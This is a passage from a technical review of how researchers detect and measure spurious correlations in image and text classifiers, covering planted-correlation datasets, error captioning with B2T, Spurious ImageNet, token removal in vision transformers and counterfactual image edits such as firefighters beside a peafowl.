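In the one-to-one design, each of the four breeds has its own usual background. In the hard version, for instance, most of the training bulldogs are in the jungle and most of the dachshunds are in the mountains. A breed's usual background appears in 97% of its pictures in one half of the training data and 87% in the other, and the rest show a background that all the breeds share. In the hard version's test set, each breed has another breed's usual background, so the bulldogs are in the mountains. The easy version works the same way, but in the medium version the test corgis are in snow, which appears in none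 of that version's training pictures.

In the many-to-many design, two breeds share two backgrounds. In the hard version, the training pictures show bulldogs and dachshunds only on beaches or in snow, and labradors and corgis only in mountains or deserts. The test set swaps the two pairs of backgrounds. A beach therefore narrows the breed to bulldog or dachshund in training, but the dogs on beaches in the test set are labradors and corgis.

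A model that used only the background would score zero on five of the six test sets. On the sixth, the medium one-to-one version, it could label some of the corgis in snow correctly by chance. The table shows the test accuracy, in per cent, of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

| Design | Version | Standard training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | Easy | 77.5 | 80.6 |
| One-to-one | Medium | 76.6 | 76.0 |
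| One-to-one | Hard | 71.3 | 77.0 |
| Many-to-many | Easy | 83.8 | 80.0 |
| Many-to-many | Medium | 53.1 | 61.0 |
| Many-to-many | Hard | 58.7 | 60.9 |

On new pictures with the training pairings, all the methods reached 98 to 99% accuracy. The versions of a design differ in which backgrounds go with which breeds, but the correlation is equally strong in each. Even so, the accuracy of standard training on the many-to-many versions ranges from 53.1% to 83.8%. Lynch and colleagues chose the versions by how well a standard network did on them and offer no theory of why some are harder. Some of the difference may come from the test pictures, since a brown dog is probably easier to see in snow than on dirt.

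Group DRO averaged 72.6% accuracy, compared with 70.2% for standard training. Its small advantage isn't surprising for the many-to-many sets, because their training pictures include no counterexamples for the network to learn from, however the groups are weighted.

Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025), in *SpurBreast*, made a similar comparison with real medical images. They used MRI scans of more than 900 people with breast cancer and trained networks to tell slices with a tumour from slices without one. For each of several features they selected training and validation data in which the feature matched the label perfectly. In one set, for example, all the tumour slices came from Caucasian patients and all the tumour-free slices from Asian patients. The test set came from 150 randomly chosen patients. The results for ResNet-50, in per cent, were:

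| Feature matched to the label | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical alignment (image upright or flipped) | 100 | 52 |
| Magnetic field strength of the scanner | 99 | 52 |
| Ethnicity | 85 | 72 |
| Menopause status | 85 | 71 |
| Type of surgery planned | 70 | 74 |
| None, smallest random training set | 71 | 77 |

All five features predicted the label perfectly in training, so their correlations with it were equally strong, but the networks relied heavily on only two of them. Won and colleagues repeated the experiment for these two features ten times with different patients, and test accuracy stayed at about 50% each time.

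A flipped image is easy to notice, but Won and colleagues say that people can't tell by eye whether an image came from a 1.5-tesla or a 3-tesla scanner. The network could tell them apart, so a person's sense of which cues are obvious is a poor guide to what a model will learn.

The evidence for the other features is weaker. The ethnicity set had 4,974 training images, compared with 6,490 in the smallest random set, so having less data may explain some of its five-point deficit in test accuracy. But its validation accuracy was 14 points higher than with the random set, which suggests that the network made at least some use of ethnicity or something correlated with it.

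The same ambiguity can arise with text classifiers. Suppose every toxic comment in a training set were in Spanish and every harmless one in English. A classifier could fit the labels perfectly by detecting either toxicity or Spanish. Its answers on toxic English comments and harmless Spanish ones would show which it had learned, but the training set contains neither.

### The same data, different training

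A network's reliance on a planted correlation can also change when the training data stay the same. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) varied the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. One of its datasets was Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour matched the digit in 97.5% of the training pictures but not in the test set. Training normally continued until the network classified every training picture correctly.

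Barsbey and colleagues report that the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 ranged from 68.3% to 91.5%, depending on the learning rate, and that of a larger ResNet-50 from 55.7% to 86.4%. Higher learning rates generally gave higher accuracy until training became unstable. The learning rate had a smaller effect on a simple fully connected network, whose accuracy ranged from 72.7% to 76.1%. On CelebA, the worst-group accuracy of a more modern transformer network ranged from 40.9% to 48.2%.

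They propose an explanation based on the loss. Early in training, a network tends to follow the easy cue and gets the counterexamples wrong. A high learning rate makes the logits grow quickly, so the network becomes very confident in these wrong answers. With two classes, if the logits differ by *m* in favour of the class that the cue suggests, the losses are

$$\ell_{\text{usual}} = \ln(1 + e^{-m}), \qquad \ell_{\text{counterexample}} = \ln(1 + e^{m})$$

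As *m* grows, the first loss shrinks towards zero and the second grows roughly in line with *m*. With 39 ordinary pictures and one counterexample (the 97.5% ratio), when *m* is 2, the ordinary pictures have a total loss of 4.95 and the counterexample has a loss of 2.13, or 30% of the combined loss. When *m* is 6, the ordinary pictures' total falls to 0.10 and the counterexample's loss rises to 6.00, or 98%. The next update then depends almost entirely on the counterexample, so a high learning rate has a similar effect to group DRO without group labels.

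In support of this, Barsbey and colleagues found that test accuracy closely followed the largest share of the loss that came from counterexamples at any point in training. But the learning rate could be changing something else that affects both, and they acknowledge that their account is far from complete. Higher learning rates also improved accuracy on CIFAR-10, an image dataset with no planted correlation. Barsbey and colleagues attribute this to hidden spurious correlations in the dataset, but high learning rates might help networks learn better features in general. In that case, some of the gain on Colored MNIST would have nothing to do with colour.

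In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) found that networks learn spurious correlations mainly because of a small number of key samples, and that removing these samples before training reduces the networks' reliance on the correlations. Removing so few samples might barely change the correlation in the data. For example, removing 2% of the landbirds on land from Waterbirds would only lower the odds ratio from 359 to about 352. If those pictures happened to be the key ones, two datasets with almost the same correlation could produce models that rely on it to very different degrees.

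Removing the examples that caused a spurious correlation may not remove it from a model that has already learned it. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) tested methods meant to make a trained network behave as if it had never seen certain examples. One of them continues training on the remaining data. The learned correlation persisted after the examples were removed. This is close to the case missing from the earlier table, in which a model relies on a concept that isn't correlated with any class in its current training data.

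### Correlations that nobody planted

The test set breaks only the correlation that the researchers chose. Suppose the waterbirds in Waterbirds usually looked larger than the landbirds in both the training and test images. A network that judged birds by their size would then do well on both sets. Its worst-group accuracy might be excellent, because the groups are defined by the kind of bird and the background, not by size. Group DRO and the balanced last layer reduce reliance on the concept that defines the groups, here the background, but could leave the network just as dependent on size.

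Planted correlations are also often stronger than those found elsewhere. Mulchandani and Kim criticize earlier studies for using settings in which, for example, 97% of a class's samples contained the spurious feature. Networks may respond differently to weaker cues, which are also harder to find in individual examples.

The result applies only to the network trained on the altered data. Won and colleagues' experiment shows that a network can learn to detect tumours by the scanner's field strength if the two always go together. A hospital's own tumour detector, trained on scans from both kinds of machine, may not have learned to do this, and finding out would require testing it.

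## Evidence from a trained model's mistakes

A hospital can learn something about its tumour detector by looking at which ordinary scans it gets wrong. Similarly, if a bird classifier mislabels many of the waterbirds photographed in forests but few of those on lakes, the forest may be misleading it. But nobody has controlled for other differences between the two sets of pictures, and the birds in forests could be harder to see.

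### Captioning the misclassified pictures

*Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* presents a method called Bias-to-Text (B2T), which describes a model's mistakes in words. It has four steps for each class:

1. Run the classifier on the validation pictures of the class, and separate the ones it gets wrong from the ones it gets right.
2. Use the captioning model ClipCap to describe each misclassified picture.
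3. Use YAKE, a program that extracts keywords, to pick up to 20 common words or short phrases from the captions.
4. Use CLIP to check whether each keyword fits the misclassified pictures better than the others.

The score of a keyword *a* in the last step is

$$s(a) = \text{sim}(a, D_{\text{wrong}}) - \text{sim}(a, D_{\text{correct}})$$

where sim is the average similarity between the keyword and the pictures in each set, as in the class-specificity score. This step removes words such as "bird", which appear in the captions whether or not the classifier was right. For a network fitted to Waterbirds with standard training, "bird" had a score of −0.09 for the waterbird class, while "forest" had 2.27 and "bamboo forest" 3.61. (The difference between two cosine similarities can't exceed 2, so the published scores are presumably multiplied by 100.)

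A high-scoring keyword is negatively correlated with the class because it describes the pictures that the model failed to recognise. For the class "blond" in CelebA, B2T found the keyword "man". The classifier recognised 86.0% of blond people overall but only 38.2% of those linked to "man".

For the landbird class, the keyword with the highest score was "seagull", followed by "beach". No landbird in the dataset is a gull, so ClipCap had probably made the same mistake as the classifier and identified birds by the sea as seabirds. Although the keyword is wrong about the birds, it still gives good reason to suspect that the classifier relies on the background.

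B2T also found previously unknown patterns. The paper used CLIP as an ImageNet classifier and examined the classes that were hardest for it. CLIP recognised 30.0% of the ants, but only 20.9% of those linked to the keyword "flower", which it tended to label "bee". It recognised 70.8% of the gymnastics bars in the class "horizontal bar", but only 9.5% of those linked to "playground", which it confused with swings.

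Both results have other possible explanations. "Swings" was also a keyword for the horizontal bars, and if a playground picture shows both, "swing" is a correct description of part of it. "Bee" was a keyword for the ants, so some of those pictures may show bees and have the wrong label. B2T found such errors elsewhere, including bees that ImageNet labels "fly". ClipCap could also have mistaken ants for bees. It is built on CLIP, so the captions, the scores and the classifier here all depend on models of the same family, which may make the same mistakes.

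The paper defines bias more broadly than a learned spurious correlation, as any attribute whose pictures the model often misclassifies. On a collection of artistic versions of ImageNet's classes, a ResNet-50 correctly classified 52.8% of all pictures and 19.4% of those linked to "hand drawn illustration". It may do worse on drawings only because it was trained mostly on photographs, without becoming more likely to predict any particular class. For wardrobes, the top keyword was "cave". One of the pictures shows a dark corner of a home in Tanzania, which the classifier labelled "poncho". The picture contains no cave, and unfamiliar furniture or poor light could explain the error.

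To validate the score, the paper compares it with a measure of accuracy for the waterbird class and reports a correlation of −0.95. But it computes both from the same similarities and the same mistakes, so a strong correlation was almost guaranteed. The percentage of correct answers for each keyword matches the score less closely. "Forest" scored higher than "branch", but the classifier got 61.5% of the pictures linked to "forest" right and only 35.7% of those linked to "branch". Getting 5 of 14 pictures right would give 35.7%, so the groups may be too small to rank.

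The score also doesn't measure how many mistakes a model makes. Assume, as before, that a keyword's similarity is higher by a fixed amount *g* for pictures that show the concept. Then

$$s(a) = g\,\big[P(C=1 \mid \text{wrong}) - P(C=1 \mid \text{correct})\big]$$

Suppose a class has 50 pictures with a forest and 50 without. If a network misclassifies 30 of the forest pictures and 3 of the others, forests appear in 91% of its mistakes and 30% of its correct answers, a difference of 61 points. If a better network misclassifies only 3 pictures, all with forests, the shares are 100% and 48%, a difference of 52 points. The better network makes a tenth as many mistakes on forest pictures, but its score for "forest" is only about 15% lower. This may be why the paper's score for "forest" fell only from 2.27 to 1.97 when group DRO, which considerably improves worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, replaced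 standard training.

### Pictures of a feature without the object

B2T finds mistakes only on pictures already collected for a class. In 2022, Neuhaus and colleagues instead looked for pictures that would cause mistakes. They wanted photographs that show a feature associated with an ImageNet class but not the class itself, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird.

To find candidate features, they used a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to the pixels. For each class they multiplied every number in the embedding by its weight for that class. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which data vary, on these products for the training pictures of the class. This splits the logit into separate contributions:

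$$z_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + \text{constant}$$

One contribution to the hummingbird logit was high for pictures with feeders. About 15% of the training pictures of hummingbirds showed a feeder, and another 15% showed part of one.

To see what each contribution α responded to, they started with a plain grey image and altered it to make α as large as possible. For each class, a person looked at ten such images, along with the training pictures with the highest α and heat maps of the relevant regions. Labelling all 1,000 classes took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

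Neuhaus and colleagues then sorted the 9 million photographs in OpenImages, a public collection, by α. For each of 100 features, they chose 75 photographs that two people agreed contained the feature but not the class object. They named the resulting test set Spurious ImageNet.

They describe two ways such a feature can cause mistakes. In a *spurious class extension*, the model extends a class to pictures that show only the feature, as when it labels an empty feeder "hummingbird" or graffiti "freight car". Test accuracy can't reveal this if the test set has no empty feeders. A *spurious shared feature* appears in two classes, but more often in one. In ImageNet, jets of water appear with both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so models label many fountains "fireboat". These mistakes lower the test accuracy for fountains. The same feature can cause both kinds of mistake.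 Models also labelled bees on a feeder "hummingbird", although ImageNet has a class for bees.

Neuhaus and colleagues compared models by their AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen picture of a class, such as hummingbird, gets a higher predicted probability for that class than a randomly chosen picture of the feature alone. A model that doesn't rely on the feature should score close to 1. A large network, ConvNeXt-L, averaged 0.803 over the 100 classes when trained only on ImageNet, and 0.910 when first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection that has separate classes for bird feeders and flags.

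The AUC can make the problem look smaller than it is, because it depends only on how the network ranks the pictures by probability. The better of these two networks had an AUC of 0.93 for "quill", but it labelled more than 70% of the pictures of handwriting without a quill as "quill".

But that percentage doesn't estimate how often handwriting misleads a model in general, because Neuhaus and colleagues selected for mistakes. They only accepted a photograph if at least two of four classifiers predicted the class. In a small test without this filter, their robust ResNet-50 labelled 6 of 10 bird feeders "hummingbird", 8 of 10 canal-side buildings "gondola" and 7 of 10 American flags "flagpole". These results are more informative about typical photographs, but with only 10 pictures of feeders, the true rate for them could plausibly range from about 26% to 88%.

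A picture of an empty feeder also has no correct label among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a weak association might be enough to decide the prediction, as with the scenes without birds. A high probability is stronger evidence than the predicted label alone, and the robust network gave "hummingbird" an average probability of 0.57 on the ten feeders. Something in those pictures must have favoured that class over the 999 others, but it could have been a garden or red flowers rather than the feeder. Many of the hummingbird pictures in Spurious ImageNet show red flowers and no feeder.

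In 2025, *SpurLens* tested language models that take images on the same 100 classes. GPT-4 proposed 32 cues for each class, and the paper reports the cue with the largest accuracy gap between pictures with and without it. For the tench, Llama 3.2 was 22.0 points more accurate with reeds in the picture, and GPT-4o-mini was 5.3 points more accurate. Each gap compares only 50 pictures from the top of a ranking by that cue with 50 from the bottom. If a model recognised 90% of tench whatever the background, a single gap would have a standard error of 6 points, and the largest of 32 independent gaps would average about 12 points by chance. Chance could therefore explain GPT-4o-mini's gap, though Llama 3.2's is hard to explain that way.

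### Sorting ImageNet errors by cause

In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) tried to determine how many of a model's mistakes are due to spurious correlations. They studied 962 models, using a program that assigns a cause to each error.

The program first removes errors that are due to problems with the labels. ImageNet gives each picture one label, so if a picture of an ox in front of a barn is labeled "ox", the answer "barn" counts as an error even though it is correct. Such missing labels accounted for up to 60% of a model's errors. In an earlier study that Peychev and colleagues cite, experts reviewed 676 mistakes by two leading models and found that in 298 of them (44%) the model was right, the picture was ambiguous or the original label had a problem. Anyone who infers a correlation from errors without inspecting them may therefore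 be counting correct answers as evidence.

Next, the program looks for confusions between similar classes, objects that have no class in ImageNet, and unusual examples of a class. It considers spurious correlations only after these checks, using a list of pairs of classes that often appear together. Peychev and colleagues made the list by collecting pairs of labels from pictures to which people had given several labels. They removed pairs of similar classes and pairs that occurred only once, which left 1,019. If the model's wrong answer and one of the correct labels form a pair on the list, the program attributes the error to a spurious correlation. In one example, the model answers "ski" for a picture of a person in a ski mask in the Alps, although the picture contains no skis.

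For the best models, this rule accounted for up to 15% of the errors on man-made objects, which made spurious correlations the second most common cause of error for those classes. The share was much smaller for animals and other organisms.

Peychev and colleagues compared the program with the panel's judgements of 378 errors by one model, ViT-3B. The counts for spurious correlations were:

| | Program: spurious correlation | Program: other cause or unexplained | Total |
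|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: spurious correlation | 7 | 45 | 52 |
| Experts: other cause | 24 | 302 | 326 |
| Total | 31 | 347 | 378 |

The experts agreed with only 7 of the program's 31 attributions, and the program missed 45 of the experts' 52. Peychev and colleagues report that the program's cause matched the experts' for 73.1% of the errors it could explain, but most of those matches concerned similar classes. The experts can also be wrong. Of the 85 errors to which they and the program assigned different causes, Peychev and colleagues considered the experts' choice clearly better in only 32. Even so, the 15% figure is at best a rough estimate, and a single attribution is weak evidence that a model relied on a particular feature.

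The rule also covers a different set of concepts from the definition based on class-neutral concepts. A ski mask is not class-neutral in ImageNet because it is a core feature of the class "ski mask". ImageNet has no class for firefighters, so they can't be on the list of pairs, and the rule can't be used to attribute a mistaken "fire truck" prediction to a firefighter.

### When the usual feature is missing

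The program also leaves out mistakes that a model makes because a familiar cue is absent. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, looked for reliance on such cues in 232 ImageNet classes. For each class, they took the five numbers in a robust network's embedding that contributed most to the class's logit on average, and showed paid workers the pictures and regions in which each number was highest. The workers judged whether the highlighted region belonged to the object. They decided that it did not in 160 of the 1,160 cases, and those 160 were spread over 93 classes.

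Singla and Feizi then added noise to those regions and measured how much accuracy fell. For "drake", the male duck, the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 dropped by more than 40% when the noise was in a spurious region, but by less than 5% when it was in a core one. The network apparently relied more on the surroundings than on the duck. Peychev and colleagues cite a similar finding by Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, who built a dataset called Hard ImageNet from classes with strong spurious cues. For some classes, models became much less accurate when the cues were absent or removed.

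A cue may be necessary for a model to predict a class without being sufficient. For example, a network might need water in the picture to recognise a drake, yet never predict "drake" for an empty pond. Neuhaus and colleagues criticise the noise experiments for not showing whether a feature alone would trigger a class. Their own pictures don't show whether a feature is necessary, since a network that labels empty feeders "hummingbird" may still recognise every hummingbird in a bare sky.

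Natural pictures without a cue can also be easier or harder to classify for other reasons. *Corner Cases* (2025) found that in ImageNet, the strength of the spurious cues in the background is related to the object's size and position, and larger objects tend to have weaker cues. Size is therefore unlikely to explain why a model does worse when the cue is missing, because the objects in those pictures tend to be larger. But if a model does worse when a cue is prominent, the object may just be too small. This could explain some of the large drop in accuracy on "car wheel" pictures that show more of the car, since the wheel takes up less of the picture.

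### Groups of comments

For text, researchers usually compare a model's accuracy across predefined groups. CivilComments has annotations for eight identities, including "male" and "female". Ravuru and Srivastava combine each identity with the two labels to make 16 groups, such as toxic comments that mention women and harmless comments that mention women. The groups can overlap, because a comment may mention several identities. In 2026, they found that a BERT model with standard training averaged 92.6% accuracy on the test set but only 59.0% on its worst group.

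A gap like this can arise even when the model does not rely on mentions of identity. Suppose a tenth of the comments in a collection are toxic. A classifier that labels every comment harmless would not use identity words at all, but it would have an average accuracy of 90% and a worst-group accuracy of zero, because it would get every toxic comment wrong.

As with pictures of birds, comparing only examples with the same label helps but doesn't prove that the model relies on the spurious feature. Even if the model flags harmless comments more often when they mention women, it might be reacting to angry language that stops short of being toxic, since people may be more likely to mention an identity when arguing about politics. Ravuru and Srivastava accept that such differences in error rates may have other causes, so they use them only as a first screen, before editing the texts.

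Small groups add to the problem because worst-group accuracy is the lowest of several uncertain figures. If a model's true accuracy were 75% in each of 16 separate groups, and each group had 100 test comments, the lowest measured accuracy would average about 67%. Chance variation of this size can't explain a gap of more than 33 points, but it could determine which group comes last. It would be worth checking whether the same group comes last on a fresh sample before attributing the low accuracy to a particular identity.

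### Correlations that cause no mistakes

Some earlier methods searched for features associated with a model's failures. Singla and Feizi object that these methods have no mistake to examine when a model gives the right answer for the wrong reason. If a network used the background to classify every picture correctly, no background would be associated with failure, and these methods would find nothing.

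In ice-hockey photographs, the puck is often tiny and sometimes isn't visible, but models can still correctly predict the ImageNet class "puck" because they recognise the players and the rink. One of the stronger networks that Neuhaus and colleagues tested assigned the label "puck" to every picture in Spurious ImageNet that showed ice hockey without a puck. They conclude that the network had never learned what a puck looks like. On the usual test set, answering "puck" for an ice-hockey picture would be marked correct.

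B2T works well on Waterbirds partly because half of the waterbirds in the validation set are on land. If the validation set had the same proportions as the training set, only 5 of every 100 waterbirds would be on land. If the classifier got three of those five wrong, B2T would have just three captions from which to extract "forest", mixed with captions from unrelated mistakes. If the validation set had no waterbirds on land, B2T would have no such captions to work from.

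The pictures most likely to expose a correlation are therefore the least likely to appear in a validation set drawn from the same source as the training data. Neuhaus and colleagues searched millions of other photographs for such pictures, which requires a suitable collection and some idea of what to look for. Păduraru and colleagues instead looked for concepts in the classifier's weights, which requires no counterexamples.

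## Evidence from adding or removing a concept

A researcher can edit a photograph to create a combination that existing collections may not contain, such as a firefighter beside a peafowl. The original and edited versions are the two inputs that Δ<sub>*k*</sub> compares, one with the concept and one without it. Running the model in question on both tests that model directly. Ideally, the edit changes only the concept, whereas ordinary photographs with and without a concept can differ in many other ways. This test can also reveal a correlation that has never caused a mistake.

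### Firefighters beside a peafowl

Păduraru and colleagues tested three concepts that they had found in the weights of a classifier, CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet. For each test, they wrote one prompt that named only an ImageNet class and a second prompt, such as "firemen and a peafowl", that added the concept. They made 1,000 pictures per prompt with the image generator FLUX.1-dev and checked by hand that the pictures matched the prompts. The table gives the results in per cent.

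| Class shown | Added to the picture | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it | Induced class | Induced class predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firemen | 100.0 | 5.3 | Fire truck | 93.4 |
| Mexican hairless dog | A man in a chair reading a newspaper | 47.5 | 0.9 | Crossword | 36.6 |
| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8 | 10.6 | American lobster | 37.2 |

The classifier never predicted the induced class when the concept was absent. Păduraru and colleagues write in their abstract that such concepts cut ImageNet accuracy by up to 95%. That figure is for one of 1,000 classes, on generated pictures, and not for ImageNet as a whole, whose photographs seldom if ever show a peafowl with a firefighter.

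The three falls in accuracy also differ in which classes gained the lost predictions. For the peafowl, "fire truck" gained 93.4 of the 94.7 points that the correct class lost. For the Mexican hairless dog, "crossword" gained 36.6 of 46.6 points. For the Bernese mountain dog, "American lobster" gained only 37.2 of 89.2 points, and other classes gained the remaining 52.0. Some of those other predictions may have been reasonable, because ImageNet has classes for carbonara and for plates, and a prediction of "carbonara" for a dog beside a dish of pasta is close to what the image shows. The newspaper prompt has a similar problem, because it also adds a man and a chair, and ImageNet has several classes of chair.

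These figures are counts of predicted labels, so they don't give Δ<sub>*k*</sub> directly. But a small change in probability probably doesn't explain the peafowl result, because the classifier recognised the peafowl in every picture without firemen.

### Would any companion have done the same?

Păduraru and colleagues report no control in which a neutral object appears beside the animal. Adding any object to a picture can make the animal smaller, hide part of it or give the classifier a second subject to choose from. If adding a gardener beside the peafowl lowered accuracy from 100% to 90%, for example, then 10.0 points of the 94.7-point drop would come from adding any object at all, and the other 84.7 would be specific to firefighters.

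Such a control would probably not change the conclusion for the peafowl, because nearly all the mistakes were "fire truck", and crowding alone should have spread them over many classes. The control matters more for the Bernese mountain dog, where more than half of the lost predictions went to classes other than the one Păduraru and colleagues expected. It could also help identify the concept. If police officers or builders in yellow helmets had the same effect as firefighters, "firefighter" would be too specific a name for what the classifier responds to.

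The image generator, FLUX.1-dev, presumably learned from photographs in which firefighters stand near hoses, hydrants and fire stations, so it may also have drawn these around the peafowl, even when it drew no truck. The prompts without the concept began "a photo of", while those with it did not, which could have affected the style of the pictures. Păduraru and colleagues argue that the generated pictures are not unusual for the classifier, because its accuracy on the pictures without the concept was about the same as on the real ones. But this comparison doesn't cover the pictures with the concept.

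Păduraru and colleagues also made 40 pictures with a different generator, ChatGPT-4o. Half showed only a peafowl, and half showed a peafowl with a firefighter but no fire truck. A linear probe on CLIP classified all 20 peafowl-only pictures correctly, but only 10 of the 20 with a firefighter, and it labelled the other 10 "fire truck". This supports the direction of the effect but not its size, because with 10 correct out of 20, the true accuracy could plausibly be from 27% to 73%, well above the 5.3% for the FLUX pictures. They report the same result for real photographs found through Google News, but don't give the number of photographs.

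Editing a single photograph keeps more of it fixed than generating two separate ones, but a program that removes an object has to fill the gap. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), which removes objects from scenes to see how much descriptions of the scenes change, identifies two problems with this method. The program fills the gap based on patterns it learned in training, so the result may partly reflect the program. The comparison also assumes that the removal made no other meaningful difference. To address the first problem, the researchers remade all their edited pictures with a very different program, and the main differences between models and people remained.

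*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) addresses unintended changes during the edit. Its method trains a second classifier to predict the label from the spurious features alone, and uses it to penalise edits that alter those features. This requires knowing which features to protect. For example, the method could keep an edit to a bird's bill from changing the forest only if someone had already identified the forest as a spurious feature.

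### The same pictures, other networks

Păduraru and colleagues also gave their pictures to dozens of other networks trained on ImageNet. Some of these networks have two sets of weights, an older set and a newer one produced by a different training procedure. The table shows the accuracy of several networks in per cent. All of them recognised the peafowl in every picture without firemen.

| Network | Weights | Peafowl with firemen | Bernese mountain dog alone | Bernese mountain dog with shrimp and pasta |
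|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Only set | 4.6 | 96.2 | 23.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Older | 30.1 | 73.9 | 54.5 |
| ResNet-50 | Newer | 80.1 | 99.7 | 88.4 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | Older | 42.6 | 88.1 | 67.1 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | Newer | 84.2 | 99.9 | 69.5 |
| RegNet-Y 3.2GF | Older | 33.5 | 99.4 | 90.9 |
| RegNet-Y 3.2GF | Newer | 94.6 | 98.4 | 75.4 |

The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture and learned from the same dataset, so both saw firefighters beside fire trucks equally often. But their accuracy on the pictures of peafowl with firemen differs by 50 percentage points. Every network that had both older and newer weights did better on these pictures with the newer ones. Sagawa and colleagues found the same pattern with Waterbirds, but in this case nobody deliberately put the correlation into the data.

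A network that depends less on one concept may depend more on another. With the newer weights, RegNet-Y became much better at recognising the peafowl beside firemen, but shrimp and pasta lowered its accuracy by 23.0 points, up from 8.5 with the older weights. The loss from shrimp and pasta also grew for EfficientNet-B1, from 21.0 to 30.4 points, but shrank for ResNet-50, from 19.4 to 11.3. Testing a single concept is therefore not enough to rank networks by their overall reliance on spurious correlations.

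The comparison also has weaknesses. Păduraru and colleagues report only accuracy for these networks, so it isn't known how many of ResNet-50's mistakes were "fire truck". The newer weights may just cope better with crowded pictures. One RegNet network became more accurate on the Bernese mountain dog when the shrimp were added, rising from 62.1% to 69.4%. Adding shrimp doesn't make a dog easier to recognise, so the generator probably drew the dogs somewhat differently in the two sets.

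The fine-tuned CLIP model, at 5.3%, did worse on the peafowl with firemen than every other network except AlexNet, a 2012 model. But Păduraru and colleagues chose the concept because it stood out in the weights of a CLIP classifier, and a concept chosen for its effect on one model will tend to hurt that model's results more than those of other models. The low score is therefore not good evidence that CLIP is unusually prone to spurious correlations.

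### Removing patches from a picture

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, remove parts of a picture without replacing them. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token. The models they tested cut a 224 by 224 pixel picture into 196 patches. A vision transformer can process any number of tokens, so it will still give a prediction if one is missing.

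Most other methods cover the region with grey, noise or a blur. The model may then respond to the covering itself, which Kang and colleagues call missingness bias. This bias may affect Singla and Feizi's noise experiments, but dropping the region's tokens avoids it.

For a correctly classified picture *X* of class *c*, the influence of token *t* is

$$\delta_t = p_c(X) - p_c(X_{-t})$$

where *X*<sub>−*t*</sub> is the picture without that token. This is the difference inside the average Δ<sub>*k*</sub>, for a single picture and with a patch in place of a concept. Kang and colleagues then use a bounding box, a rectangle that somebody has drawn around the object, to compare the influence of tokens outside the box with that of tokens inside it:

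$$\text{A-TSI} = \frac{\text{mean}_{t\,\in\,\text{outside}}\;\delta_t}{\text{mean}_{t\,\in\,\text{inside}}\;\delta_t}, \qquad \text{M-TSI} = \frac{\max_{t\,\in\,\text{outside}}\;\delta_t}{\max_{t\,\in\,\text{inside}}\;\delta_t}$$

A value above 1 means that the surroundings had more influence than the object. For example, a picture might have 76 tokens inside the object's box, with a mean influence of 0.004 and a maximum of 0.05. Of the 120 tokens outside the box, one contains a watermark and has an influence of 0.30, and the rest have none. The mean outside is therefore 0.0025, so A-TSI is 0.0025/0.004, or about 0.63, and the picture looks unproblematic. M-TSI is 0.30/0.05, or 6, which reveals the watermark's influence.

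On ImageNet, Kang and colleagues found that models with the same architecture relied on an object's surroundings to substantially different degrees, depending on how they were trained. In some classes, several models relied strongly on something outside the object's bounding box, such as a watermark, in many pictures.

Removing one token at a time works best for small cues. If a forest fills 60 patches, removing one leaves 59, so each patch may have almost no influence even if removing all 60 would change the classifier's output substantially. The ratios can also become very large when the tokens inside the box have little influence, even if those outside have little influence too. The method identifies a location rather than a concept, so someone has to look at the patch and decide what the model responded to. A box around a tench may also include the hands holding it, in which case the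 hands would count as part of the fish.

### Adding two words to a medical note

Păduraru and colleagues added phrases to notes from MIMIC-CXR, a collection of notes from chest examinations, leaving every other word in place. They used a classifier that decides whether a note reports a finding. The classifier's weights associated "chest examination" and "chest radiograph" with "no finding". Păduraru and colleagues attribute this to how doctors write notes, which name the disease when there is a finding and otherwise often mention the examination and say that it showed no problems.

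Adding "chest examination" to every note did not change the correct labels, but it raised the classifier's recall for "no finding" (the share of such notes that it recognised) by 2.1% and lowered its recall for notes with a finding by 2.2%. If the phrase had only confused the classifier, recall should have fallen for both kinds of note. We would expect these opposite changes if the classifier had learned a positive correlation between the phrase and "no finding".

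The effect is small, and a control phrase would help here as well. Any extra words might dilute the mention of a disease in the note's embedding and push the prediction towards "no finding". If adding "hospital record" had the same effect, the effect would not be specific to "chest examination".

Păduraru and colleagues also wrote a sentence stating that a chest examination and a chest radiograph had both found signs of disease, and the classifier labelled it "no finding". Notes with findings usually name a disease and this sentence doesn't, which may explain the mistake. Attributing it to the two phrases would require the classifier's prediction for the same sentence without them.

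### Patterns written as rules

Removing a pattern from a text is harder than adding one, because the text has to remain grammatical and keep its label. Ravuru and Srivastava automated the removal in UNMASK, their 2026 method for text classifiers. They tried it on MNLI, the dataset of premises and hypotheses.

They first showed GPT-4o small batches of unlabeled sentence pairs and asked it to find superficial patterns. It had to write each pattern as a rule that a program can run, such as one that is true if the hypothesis has more than 1.5 times as many words as the premise. This produced 625 candidate rules from a sample of 5,000 pairs. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, compared the rules with their descriptions, and GPT-4o rewrote the faulty ones. Removing duplicates left 172 rules.

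Ravuru and Srivastava then looked for correlations between rules and labels in the data. They split the sample in two and tested every combination on the larger part, correcting for the number of tests. They kept a combination if its odds ratio was at least 1.5 and it also passed on the smaller part. They dropped rules that predicted the label poorly, and rules that matched nearly all of a label's examples, since these might be part of the label's definition. From the rest they chose ten, scoring each by its odds ratio, the share of the label's examples it matched, and the share of its matches that had the label.

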